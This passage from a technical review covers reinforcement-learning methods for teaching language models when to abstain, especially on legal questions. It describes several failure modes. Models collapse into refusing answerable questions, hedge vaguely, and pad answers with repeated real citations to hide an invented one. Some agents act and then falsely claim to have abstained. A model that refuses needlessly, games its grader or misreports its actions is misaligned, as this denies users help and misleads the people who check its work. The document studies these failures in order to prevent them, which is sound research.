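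In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same with factual questions. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the NaturalQuestions dataset, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its share of correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, but its abstentions fell from 6% to zero, so it answered the remaining 43.7% of questions wrongly.

### When abstention takes over

The obvious fix is the 1, 0 and −1 scoring from the table, and it can work well. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it with GRPO to train the same Llama model to answer factual questions with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and the model abstained on the remaining 24%. Changing the abstention reward to −0.5 lowered the abstention rate to 15.4%, and changing it to 0.5 raised the rate to 33.7%, so the model responded to the reward without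 collapsing into always or never abstaining.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, had a less stable result with multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They trained two models, Granite-3.3-2B from IBM and the larger Qwen-3-4B, with four different rewards for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Granite: abstained | Granite: correct | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: correct |
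|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 78% | 15.0% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48.0% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by several points, but that can't explain a jump from 7% to 78%.

Comparing the abstention reward with what each model would earn by answering every question explains much of the difference between the models. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, which earns −0.06 on average. That is more than an abstention reward of −0.25 but less than one of 0, and Granite abstained much more often at 0 than at −0.25. Qwen got 67.5% right, which earns 0.35 on average. That is more than any abstention reward in the table, and Qwen kept answering most questions.

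Che and colleagues propose that a collapse can happen only if answering every question scores worse on average than abstaining on every question. Wei and colleagues' model began with more correct answers than wrong ones, so it didn't meet this condition. Gao and colleagues tried the same scoring on NaturalQuestions, where the Llama model began with 38.7% correct and 55.3% wrong. With the smallest of three batch sizes, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. With the larger batches, accuracy still dropped early in training. In their main comparison, the trained model abstained on 53.6% of questions and answered 34.9% correctly, fewer than before training. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". They found that, early in training, groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, like the first row of the table, outnumbered the other groups that influence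 abstention.

These groups can cause a collapse even when the reward for abstaining is small. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.05. To maximize its expected reward, the model should refuse only if its chance of being right is below 5%. It refused 99.9% of the test questions, though a model trained with no reward for refusing got 49.3% of them right. Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is easier than completing a search. The division by the standard deviation probably also contributed. A model that has not yet learned to search usually fails, and in a group of only failures and refusals, a reward of 0.05 has the same effect as a reward of 0.5.

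### Why a collapsed model stays collapsed

Abstention can spread from questions the model can't answer to ones it can. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of trivia questions it usually got right and harder ones it usually got wrong. They then tested it on 500 new questions of the easier kind. Within ten updates, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the harder questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so those questions had caused the drop.

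Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which one might expect to prevent this. Che and colleagues show why it doesn't. Suppose the model answers with probability *p*, which depends on an internal number *v* through *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). Training changes *v* at a rate proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,]$$

Here *m* is the average gain from answering, *v*₀ is the original value of *v*, and *β* is the strength of the penalty for drifting. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001. So as the model stops answering, the reward for correct answers and the pull back towards the original model both weaken.

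If *v* were separate for each question, it would recover on the easy questions, because *m* is positive for them. But *v* depends on features that different questions share, so the hard questions also lower *v* for the easy ones.

A model that answers less often receives fewer penalties, so its average reward rises towards zero as it stops answering. The reward curve therefore doesn't show the problem, which appears much sooner in the share of questions answered.

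Che and colleagues also ran the experiment once with a model of 7 billion parameters. It collapsed within ten updates, stayed collapsed for roughly 6,000 more, and then recovered. A collapse may be temporary, but few developers would keep training for that long hoping the model would recover.

The experiments were designed to test the theory, so the training mixture made answering everything a losing strategy, and the model had to choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. Refusals in ordinary prose might behave differently. But the collapse does not depend on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because these runs subtracted the group's average without dividing.

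### Adjusting the reward to the question

A fixed reward for abstaining ignores how hard each question is for the model. Gao and colleagues instead check whether any of the model's eight sampled answers is correct. If at least one is correct, correct answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1. If none are correct, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1.

They also divide training into two stages. In the first, half the questions are scored only on correctness, which keeps the model answering while it improves. On NaturalQuestions, the finished model got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed reward. When every question in the first stage was scored only on correctness, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not reverse this because there were no abstentions left to reward.

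Pan and colleagues, whose reward of 1 − 2*p* appeared in the previous section, found a problem when they used it directly in GRPO. Changing the reward for abstaining changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which changes the advantage of every other answer. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the correct answer's advantage falls from 2.12 to 1.54, even though correct answers are most worth reinforcing when they are rare. They therefore calculate the advantages with the usual scores and then add 1 − 2*p* to the abstentions alone.

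Their method beat the fixed reward on only 17 of the 31 datasets in the AbstentionBench benchmark, and this result comes from a single training run on 656 questions. The method also doesn't remove the trap. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, *p* is zero, so the method raises each abstention's advantage from 1.73 to 2.73.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the model's success rate *p* on each question in advance and set the base reward for refusing at 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is what they call the "courage" factor. If the success rate is 30%, the base reward is 0.7 when γ is 1 but 0.21 when γ is 0.2. The reward also falls whenever the model refuses more often than expected, which counteracts a collapse into constant refusal. With γ at 0.2, the model refused 24.6% of the test questions and got 45.9% right, without the supervised training that often comes first.

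Like the reward of 1 − 2*p* in the previous section, all three methods have the drawback that they depend on the model's ability and not on the law. They therefore suit the answer "I cannot tell", but not the claim that the law is open.

### When the verifier can grade "undetermined"

Nobody seems to have tested these effects with a legal verifier, so what follows is an inference from the arithmetic and two related experiments. Suppose the right verdict earns 1 and any wrong one loses 1, including a wrong "the law leaves this open". In case 1, where the correct answer is "no", a group might contain six answers of "yes" and two of "the law leaves this open". All eight are wrong and earn −1, so abstaining gains nothing. If one answer is "no", it gets a positive advantage, while "yes" and "the law leaves this open" get the same negative one. The model is therefore no longer rewarded for abstaining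 on a difficult question when the law settles it.

This protection depends on equal penalties, because with GRPO even a small difference can matter. If the penalty for wrongly calling the law open were 0.99 instead of 1, the group would again contain two different rewards, and the two abstentions would get an advantage of 1.73. The previous section recommended equal penalties because they make honesty the best policy. Allowing the answer "I cannot tell" brings back the original problem, because it earns 0 where a wrong answer earns −1.

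Equal penalties also don't stop a model from giving the same answer to every question if it can't distinguish open cases from determinate ones. Suppose 40% of the training cases are open, 30% are true and 30% are false, and the model can't tell them apart. Always answering "the law leaves this open" earns −0.2 on average, while always answering "yes" or always answering "no" earns −0.4. Training on the open cases makes "open" more likely, and this spreads to the determinate cases, much as refusal spread from hard trivia questions to easy ones. Eventually all eight answers to every question are "open". All eight earn 1 in an open case and lose 1 in a determinate one, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning, although it is wrong in 60% of cases. If only 10% of the cases were open, the same process could remove "open" from its answers altogether.

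A second experiment by Shi and colleagues is the closest to this design. They replaced 10% of their maths problems with altered versions that had no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. Refusing earned a reward of 1 on these problems and 0 on the rest. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on school maths was 85%, compared with 90%. The model evidently learned to recognise most of the unanswerable problems without starting to refuse everything.

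Zhang and colleagues got a worse result when they made 30% of their training questions unanswerable. Without supervised training first, the model refused to answer 52.2% of the test questions, and the share it got right fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. It probably could not distinguish unanswerable questions from ones where its own search had failed.

The distinction may be even harder for a legal model to make. A maths problem with a missing number has a visible gap, but a description of a 25-day repair looks much like a description of a 200-day one.

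### The mix of cases

Shi and colleagues also varied the share of unanswerable problems in the training data. A share of 1% had little effect, and 10% was enough for three of the four models, but the smallest model needed 30%. The Llama model's average accuracy on answerable problems was 25% when half of its training problems were unanswerable, compared with 36% when none were.

If the penalties are equal, a legal developer could make the three verdicts equally common, so that a model that ignores the facts scores no better with one verdict than with another. Generating cases from disputed repairs produces one true case, two false ones and one undetermined one for each repair, so a model that ignored the notice and the rent might learn to favour "no". Leaving out half of the false cases would restore the balance.

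The training cases also have to be difficult enough. When Gao and colleagues trained their model on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. Groups without a correct answer must have been rare in training, so training had little chance to reinforce abstention.

### A supervised start

Before reinforcement learning, a developer can train the model to imitate worked examples, but this does not necessarily teach it when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 searches by a stronger model as examples. With a fixed refusal reward of 0.2, their model then refused 23.9% of the test questions, compared with 92.1% without the examples. When they kept the examples but replaced the refusal reward with unanswerable training questions, the model refused only 1.8% of the test questions and got more than 40% wrong.

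The examples therefore need to include abstentions, especially if the model doesn't already abstain often. On hard maths problems, Granite almost never answered "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Jha and colleagues then gave it examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Compared with the run without these examples, wrong answers fell from 34% to 26%, but correct answers also fell, from 66% to 35%. The two runs used different abstention rewards, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

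Random replacement teaches a model to abstain without regard to the question. A legal developer could instead use pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact. For example, the answer would be "the law leaves this open" for the 25-day repair with the rent paid, and "no" for the same repair with the rent 75 days overdue.

### Filtering uniform groups

Some training methods discard groups whose responses all earn the same reward and sample others, much as Heydari and Leowald's pipeline does. This filtering avoids wasted updates, but it can't repair a collapse. Che and colleagues prove that filtering doesn't change the reward's expected effect for a given number of sampled responses, because the discarded groups contributed nothing. If a model answers only 1% of the time, about 8% of its groups of eight contain an answer, so the developer would have to sample around 13 groups to find a useful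 one.

Uniform groups are more useful as a warning. The developer can count how often all eight answers are "the law leaves this open", separately for open and determinate cases. These answers are correct in open cases, but a rising count in determinate cases suggests that the model is starting to collapse.

### Always asking for an answer

Che and colleagues address this with the separation described in the previous section, letting the model abstain only in use and never in training. Every training response therefore contains an answer that can be right or wrong, so the model can't avoid the penalties by abstaining. In their experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of questions on which the model's confidence was high enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

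They also found that the reward for correctness should have more weight than the Brier term. With equal weights, a model that is always wrong and states zero confidence gains almost nothing from becoming slightly more accurate, so it can get stuck there. They gave correctness a weight of 2. A developer could do the same with the three-verdict reward in the previous section.

In these experiments, a small added component read the model's confidence from its internal state. A tenant would instead see probabilities that the model writes in words, and Che and colleagues have not tested whether those are as reliable.

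## How can a justified abstention be told from hedging?

A verifier that checks only the final label can't distinguish a model that has compared the two readings of "a reasonable time" in case 3 from one that answers "the law leaves this open" whenever a case mentions a slow repair. To separate them, the verifier can check the model's stated grounds for abstaining. It can also change one fact in the case and see whether the answer changes as it should.

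### What an abstention should contain

This answer to case 3 would earn full credit:

> Whether you can leave without penalty depends on whether a court would consider 25 days "a reasonable time" to make the repair. You could leave if it found the delay too long, but not otherwise. Your landlord gave proper notice before coming in, so you can't rely on the rule about entry. Your rent is paid, so the exception for arrears doesn't apply. You have already given me the other facts that matter under the statute.

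The verifier can check each part against the encoding, where N stands for short notice, R for a late repair and A for arrears of more than 60 days:

| What the answer states | In case 3 | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The provision and the open term | "A reasonable time", in the rule on repairs | Changes the value of R and confirms that the verdict changes |
| The settled conditions | Proper notice; rent paid | Compares them with its own values for N and A |
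| The result under each reading | Timely: no. Late: yes | Runs the encoding once with each value of R |
| Any missing fact | None | Looks for an unstated fact that could change the outcome |

These checks don't require an opinion about whether 25 days was too long, but they do require a program to identify what the model has claimed. To make that easier, the model could add a four-field form to its advice. The form might not match the advice, so a person should compare them in a sample of cases.

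This answer would earn no credit:

> This is a complicated area of law, and the answer depends on your circumstances. A court would consider many factors, including whether the landlord made the repair within a reasonable time. You may want to speak to a lawyer.

The three-sentence answer mentions the right term but omits what happened to the other conditions and what would follow from either reading. A model could give the same answer to the tenant in case 1, where the unpaid rent decides the outcome.

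The first three checks are proposals, and nobody seems to have trained a model on them. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tried a version of the fourth outside law. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on maths problems, about 30% of which had no answer. In their example, a problem asks for *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. Saying "I don't know" to such a problem earned 0.3, and identifying what was missing earned another 0.7. A small language model judged the explanation by comparing it with a reference. The results below are for unanswerable questions from several fields:

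| Model | Abstained | Abstained and gave the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The two larger models may have abstained for good reasons without stating them in the expected way. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B abstained about as often as before but gave the right reason for 36.7% of the questions. The trained model declined 20.4% of the answerable questions, slightly more than before training.

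Giving a reward of 0.3 for a bare abstention is risky because, if the other sampled answers all earn nothing, GRPO reinforces the abstention as strongly as if it had earned a full reward. When Liang and colleagues left out the worked examples that came before reinforcement learning, the model learned to abstain on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but gave the right reason for only 8.5%. A developer training a legal model could give no reward for a bare abstention, and train on worked examples first so that some sampled answers earn full credit.

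*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also rewards a model for identifying missing information and reports gains in four model families. Like *Abstain-R1*, it does not deal with open legal terms.

### Does the named term affect the answer?

Models can name the right law without relying on it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the law they asked about. Suppose prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. The model must say first whether this violates the right to private life, then whether it violates the ban on torture.

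Seven models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers across four collections of legal questions. In the European human rights cases and US Supreme Court cases, changing the authority changed the verdict only 30.0% to 76.7% of the time. Some of the unchanged verdicts were probably right, because the same facts can violate two articles or neither. But some of the changes were probably noise, since rewording the question alone changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts in one set of human rights cases.

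A correct verdict does not show that the model worked through the conditions. In *HOLogicBench*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about legal and financial rules whose answers a proof assistant had verified. They examined 80 of the models' correct answers and found reasoning errors in 12.

The result under each reading is better evidence of a justified abstention than the name of the term, because a model can fill in the first field of the form by copying "a reasonable time" from the statute without applying it.

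### Pairs that differ in one fact

A model could also learn the full-credit answer as a template. Whenever a repair was slow, it would say that the tenant may leave if the repair was late and may not if it was timely. This is correct in case 3, so the verifier needs a second case to expose it. In the simplest pair, both tenants had proper notice and waited 25 days for a repair, but one has paid her rent and the other is 75 days behind:

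| Model | Rent paid | Rent 75 days overdue | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the statute | Open | No | Correct |
| Hedges | Open | Open | Wrong |
| Never abstains | No | No | Wrong |

The model gets credit for the pair only if both answers are right. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applies the same rule to groups of nearly identical examples in general language tasks.

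Guessing does badly under this rule. If a model ignores the facts, answering "open" with probability *a* and "no" otherwise, it gets the pair right with probability

$$a(1-a)$$

which is never more than 25%. Adding a third tenant, whose landlord entered on two hours' notice and who may therefore leave, lowers the maximum to 1 in 27, or about 4%.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task, an agent has to confirm that a policy document is the 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. It should stop if the file says 2024 but the official register says 2025. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both halves correctly in 59.5% of pairs, though newer models may do better.

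A single pair shows only that the model noticed the rent. A developer could make several changes to case 3:

| Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Rent is 75 days overdue | No |
| Landlord entered on 2 hours' notice | Yes |
| Repair took three years | Yes |
| Landlord gave 48 hours' notice instead of 30 | Still open |
| Description omits the rent | Ask about the rent |

The change from 30 to 48 hours is a control. Without controls, a model that changes its answer after any edit would get some pairs right by luck. Wu and colleagues tested three models on 250 cases, each with an original version, an edit that changed the correct answer, and an edit that did not. The models got 54.8% to 58.4% of the original cases right, but got all three versions right in only 38.0% to 47.6% of cases. In 22.8% to 34.0% of cases, the models changed their answer or gave no response after the edit that should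 have made no difference.

With an encoding, the developer can change the formal facts and have the verifier compute the new answer, but the description must then be changed to match. If it still says that the tenant "has always paid on time" after the rent becomes 75 days overdue, the model and the verifier are given different cases. *PROSE* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite descriptions of guilty defendants so that the defendants are innocent, by changing one element of the offence, and includes an instruction to replace any sentence that conflicts with the change.

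All of these studies used paired cases to look for mistakes, but none tested whether a model abstains on open legal terms but still answers when another fact settles the case.

### What to measure

A developer should report at least these three measures:

- **Abstention rate on determinate cases:** the share of determinate cases in which the model abstains.
- **False certainty on open cases:** the share of open cases in which the model gives a flat "yes" or "no".
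- **Pairs answered correctly:** the share of pairs in which both answers are right.

Suppose a test contains 100 rent pairs, so there are 100 open cases and 100 in which the answer is no:

| Model | Abstention on determinate cases | False certainty on open cases | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "open" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always says "no" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin between them | 50% | 50% | 25% |
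| Follows the statute, but says "open" in 10 cases with overdue rent | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The overall abstention rate would be a poor way to tell justified abstention from hedging, because the coin-tossing model and a perfect model both abstain in half of all cases.

Models can get the same share of pairs right in different ways, so that share is not enough by itself. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4% of pairs right, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and abstained in 65.4% of those it shouldn't, while Claude's figures were 76.5% and 79.0%.

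The developer should also report accuracy on determinate cases, since a wrong "yes" to a tenant with overdue rent does not count as an abstention. It is also useful to report the share of abstentions that give the right grounds. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the accuracy of a model's stated reason separately from how often it abstains.

If a model often abstains on determinate cases, it may be hedging or it may be unable to answer them correctly. To find out which, the developer can ask the same questions again and require a "yes" or "no". When forced to choose, the collapsed model in the experiment by Che and colleagues was still nearly always right on the easy questions, so it had been abstaining on questions it could answer. If a model does no better than chance on this test, it probably abstained because it couldn't work out the answers.

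### Ways to game the checks

A model can hedge by naming an open term that doesn't affect the verdict. In case 1, it might answer that the outcome depends on whether the repair took a reasonable time. The verifier can change R, find that the answer is still "no", and withhold the reward. With a longer statute, the model might list every vague word so that the list includes a right one. To prevent this, the verifier can require every term on the list to be able to change the verdict.

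This check can also reject a justified abstention if the doubt concerns something the encoding leaves out, such as a burst pipe, so people should review some of the abstentions the verifier rejects.

A model can also give a definite answer and add a caveat, such as "You may leave, although a court might see it differently." Some graders could count this as abstaining. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), the instructions for the language-model judge exclude direct answers that lack sufficient caveats or uncertainty, so a direct answer with enough of them seems to be allowed to count. Liu and colleagues are stricter and require an explicit refusal or a request for clarification. For tasks that change something, they also check the record of what the agent did. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it acted anyway and then claimed to have abstained.

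For written advice, the form could include a verdict field, and the verifier would grade a "yes" there as a "yes" whatever caveats surround it. The model could still write "open" and add that 25 days was probably too long. As long as the model gives the correct result under each reading, the verifier need not deduct credit for the extra opinion.

Language-model judges are easier to satisfy than a solver. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a model to decide whether evidence supports a causal claim. Its refusals named the specific defect in the evidence, such as survivorship bias, and it wrongly refused only 1.1% of 281 sound claims. Yin also trained a comparison model on examples that matched claims with the wrong answers. That model refused 91.1% of the sound claims, yet the automatic judge rated 56.2% of its responses to defective claims as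 correct. Separate model sessions, blind to which model wrote each response, rated only 5% as correct. No humans rated the responses, so the lower figure is also uncertain. Length can also influence a learned grader, as Franzone and colleagues found with legal reward models.

Even a check that compares an answer with real legal texts can go wrong if it rewards a proportion. In the citation experiment from the first section, the reward was the share of a response's citations that were authentic. A response with two real citations and one invented one scores 0.67. If the model repeats the real ones nine more times, the score rises to 11/12, or 0.92, although the invented citation is still there. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* gives these results:

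| Training | Authenticity reward | Score for applying statutes | Citations per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 |
| GRPO, with the reward always on | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 |
| Reward switched off when progress stalled | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 |

With GRPO, the authenticity reward rose by 0.392, but the model barely improved at applying statutes. Dilution can account for most of the rise. If a response with the first row's averages gained only real citations until it had 12.46 in total, its score would rise from 0.54 to about 0.88. The method in the last row monitors performance on separate cases. When progress stalls, it switches off the reward and restores the best earlier version of the model. This reduced the repetition but did not eliminate it.

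A verifier that scored the share of true statements in an abstention would have the same weakness. The model could state in six different ways that the landlord gave proper notice, and those true statements would outweigh a mistake about the rent. A safer verifier would check each required part once and give credit only if all of them are right.

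## What have experiments on legal abstention found?

Several teams have measured whether AI systems abstain on legal questions when they should. In these experiments, a system should abstain because its program failed, two of its answers disagree, or part of the law is missing from its prompt or memory. None of the experiments includes a case like the 25-day repair, in which the model has every fact and the whole statute but the answer is still undetermined.

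### Refusing to calculate someone's tax

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested language models on the 100 cases in the SARA dataset that ask how much tax someone owes. An answer counted as right only if it matched the true figure to the nearest dollar. The models worked in three ways:

1. The model read the statutes and the case, and calculated the tax itself.
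2. The model translated the statutes and the case into Prolog, and a solver ran the program.
3. The model translated only the case, and the solver combined it with statutes that experts had already encoded. The prompt included the five most similar cases with their expert translations.

With a solver, the system refused if the program failed to return an answer in the right format or was still running after 10 seconds. In some set-ups, the team also ran the model twice, and the system refused unless both runs gave the same figure. The models never had to decide whether to refuse. When a model calculated the tax directly and only once, the system never refused.

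Jurayj and colleagues then estimated what each system would cost a company that paid for its mistakes. If $y_i$ is the true tax in case $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the true tax minus the system's figure, the average cost in dollars is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\begin{cases} -\Delta_i & \text{if } \Delta_i < 0 \\ 0.2\,\Delta_i & \text{if } \Delta_i > \max(5000,\ 0.1\,y_i) \\ 270 & \text{if the system refused} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

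Suppose someone owes $20,000 in tax. If the system calculates $21,000, the cost is the $1,000 she overpays. If it calculates $12,000, the $8,000 shortfall is large enough for the 20% penalty in American tax law, so the cost is $1,600. A $4,000 shortfall is too small for the penalty and costs nothing. A refusal to answer costs $270, the average amount an American spends on filing a tax return.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Average cost |
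|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| o3, calculating directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, writing its own encoding | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, expert encoding | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, expert encoding, two runs | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1, expert encoding | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, expert encoding, two runs | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
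| GPT-4.1, expert encoding checked against a direct calculation | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

The paper's text attributes the $15.78 to the set-up with two runs, but its results table lists that figure for one run and $29.28 for two. The table must be right, because ten refusals in 100 cases already cost $27 per case.

Checking GPT-4.1's answers against a direct calculation eliminated every wrong answer, but the system then refused to answer more than half the cases. It cost nine times as much as a single run of GPT-5, which got nine cases wrong. So if each refusal costs $270, avoiding every error isn't worth it.

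Whether a second run saves money depends on the size of the errors it catches. With GPT-4.1, it added nine refusals, which cost $24.30 per case, but reduced the cost of errors from $234.49 to $2.28 per case. A few huge errors probably account for most of that saving, since the estimate of $247.99 has a margin of error of about $342. With GPT-5, the second run reduced the wrong answers from nine to six, but errors cost $2.28 per case with or without it. The three mistakes it caught were presumably small underpayments, to which the formula assigns no cost, and the five extra refusals nearly doubled the total cost.

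The number of refusals is a poor measure of how hard the law was. Given the same cases and expert encoding, the system refused 44 when DeepSeek-R1 translated them and 4 when DeepSeek-V3 did. R1 is the reasoning version of V3, and Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training for long reasoning may make models worse at the simpler task of imitating example translations.

None of the refusals in this study can reflect open texture, because SARA's creators removed the ambiguities from its statutes. The formula also could not score a case that the law leaves open, because it needs to know the correct tax. In the sixth section's home-sale example, nobody could have calculated the cost of a definite answer until the regulations settled the size of the exemption.

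### When the supporting passage is missing

Franzone and colleagues trained graders to prefer an abstention when a model lacks the passage it needs. Their dataset, LegalRewardBench, starts from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each with ten passages from a legal handbook. One of the ten passages supports the answer in half of the versions, while the team removed that passage and everything else on the same topic from the other half.

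Four language models answered every version, and another language model labelled their responses. The team then compared the responses in pairs and kept the 1,220 pairs with a clear winner:

| Supporting passage | The two responses | Preferred | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | One answers, one abstains | The answer | 610 |
| Removed | One answers, one abstains | The abstention | 347 |
| Present | Both answer | The better supported, more correct or more complete answer | 263 |

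The models abstained more often when the remaining passages were obviously irrelevant. They abstained 95% of the time when the team chose those passages at random, but only 74% of the time when a search engine chose passages that shared words with the question.

A grader that picks at random prefers the right response in 50% of pairs. Ministral-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 59.3% before training and 84.9% after the best training. Gemma 2-2B, which has about 2 billion, rose from 61.8% to 81.4%. The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. On the 156 pairs in the final test set, it raised Ministral's score from 56.4% to 91.7%. Training the model only to imitate the preferred responses raised its score to 58.3%.

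Most of the improvement came after the team dealt with response length. When the passage was missing, the preferred abstentions averaged 12 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected answers averaged 104. A common way to score a response is to add the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. Each logarithm is negative, so long responses tend to score badly. Suppose the logarithms average −0.5 for a 104-token answer and −1 for a 12-token abstention. The answer scores −52 and the abstention −12, so the abstention scores higher whether or not the passage is there. If the grader averages the logarithms instead, the answer scores higher.

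The team used the average for LegalRewardBench. But the pairs still differed in length, and training on them raised Ministral's score only to 61.9%. The team then had a language model rewrite the short responses to be longer. Training on the rewritten legal pairs raised the score to 81.8%, and adding general pairs from outside law raised it to 84.9%.

However, the rewriting also changed what the grader could learn from the pairs. Where a model had needlessly refused to answer, the team replaced the refusal with an invented answer of similar length. These pairs made up half the collection and could otherwise have taught the grader to penalise hedging. The team rewrote the test pairs too, so a score of 84.9% does not show that the grader would mark down a needless "I can't tell". There is some evidence from outside law that it would. On a general benchmark with a separate test of refusals to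 answerable questions, Ministral's score rose from 74.4% to 93.0%.

The trained grader also improved on 500 questions about American housing statutes, each with the relevant text attached. Before training, Ministral almost always chose "yes", so it was right on every question whose answer was yes and on 0.3% of those whose answer was no. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions. But every question had a yes-or-no answer, so the test did not measure performance on open cases.

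LegalRewardBench does not allow for open cases either. Under its instructions for judging correctness, a response is wrong if it gives "no clear bottom-line answer". In their example, the reference answer is "Yes, if the claimant files within thirty days", and "It depends on the facts" is incorrect. That is fair, because the response leaves out a clear rule. But a model that explained why a court could go either way on a 25-day repair would probably fail too, unless the reference answer said the same.

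Franzone and colleagues did not use their graders to train another model, so they do not know whether the gains would lead to better legal answers.

### When the right authority is missing

American judges often cite a case and add a short statement of what it decided, called its holding. In the CaseHOLD dataset, a model reads a passage with this statement removed and picks the right holding from five. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) added a sixth option, "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" correct.

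He tested ten models. Six were ordinary language models, and the other four were "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Here are five of the ten:

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 81.1% | 2.6% |
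| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev picked a wrong holding least often, but it also rejected the right holding in about a quarter of the cases where that holding was available. All six language models abstained needlessly in fewer than 8% of such cases but picked a wrong holding far more often than Jev did. The language models ran at low reasoning settings with a single prompt, so other settings might give different results.

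Asking a language model how sure it is may not help much. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding for 60% of those where none was right, and its stated confidence in those answers averaged 91%.

Demir also used one model to check another, much as the tax study compared two runs. With Gemini alone, 18.4% of all questions ended in a wrong citation, and 3.0% went to a human reviewer although the right holding was in the list. When the system accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4% and needless reviews rose to 12.7%. If a wrong citation is five times as bad as a needless review, the totals per 100 questions are:

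| System | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 5 × 18.4 + 3.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemini, checked by pplx-decider | 5 × 9.4 + 12.7 | 59.7 |

The check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least 1.08 times as bad as a needless review, which is surely true when the citation might reach a court. Demir knows of no estimate of the real ratio.

One part of the study did train a model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, to abstain on legal questions. Before training, it chose "none" in 58.1% of the cases where a right holding was available. Training on 10,000 labelled questions cut this to 7.2% and raised overall accuracy from 43.6% to 74.9%. But when no holding was right, the trained model picked one more often, in 38.1% of cases, up from 21.8%. Still, the probability it gave to "none" became much better at separating questions with a right holding from those without one, and the score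 for this rose from 0.66 to 0.89 (chance is 0.5).

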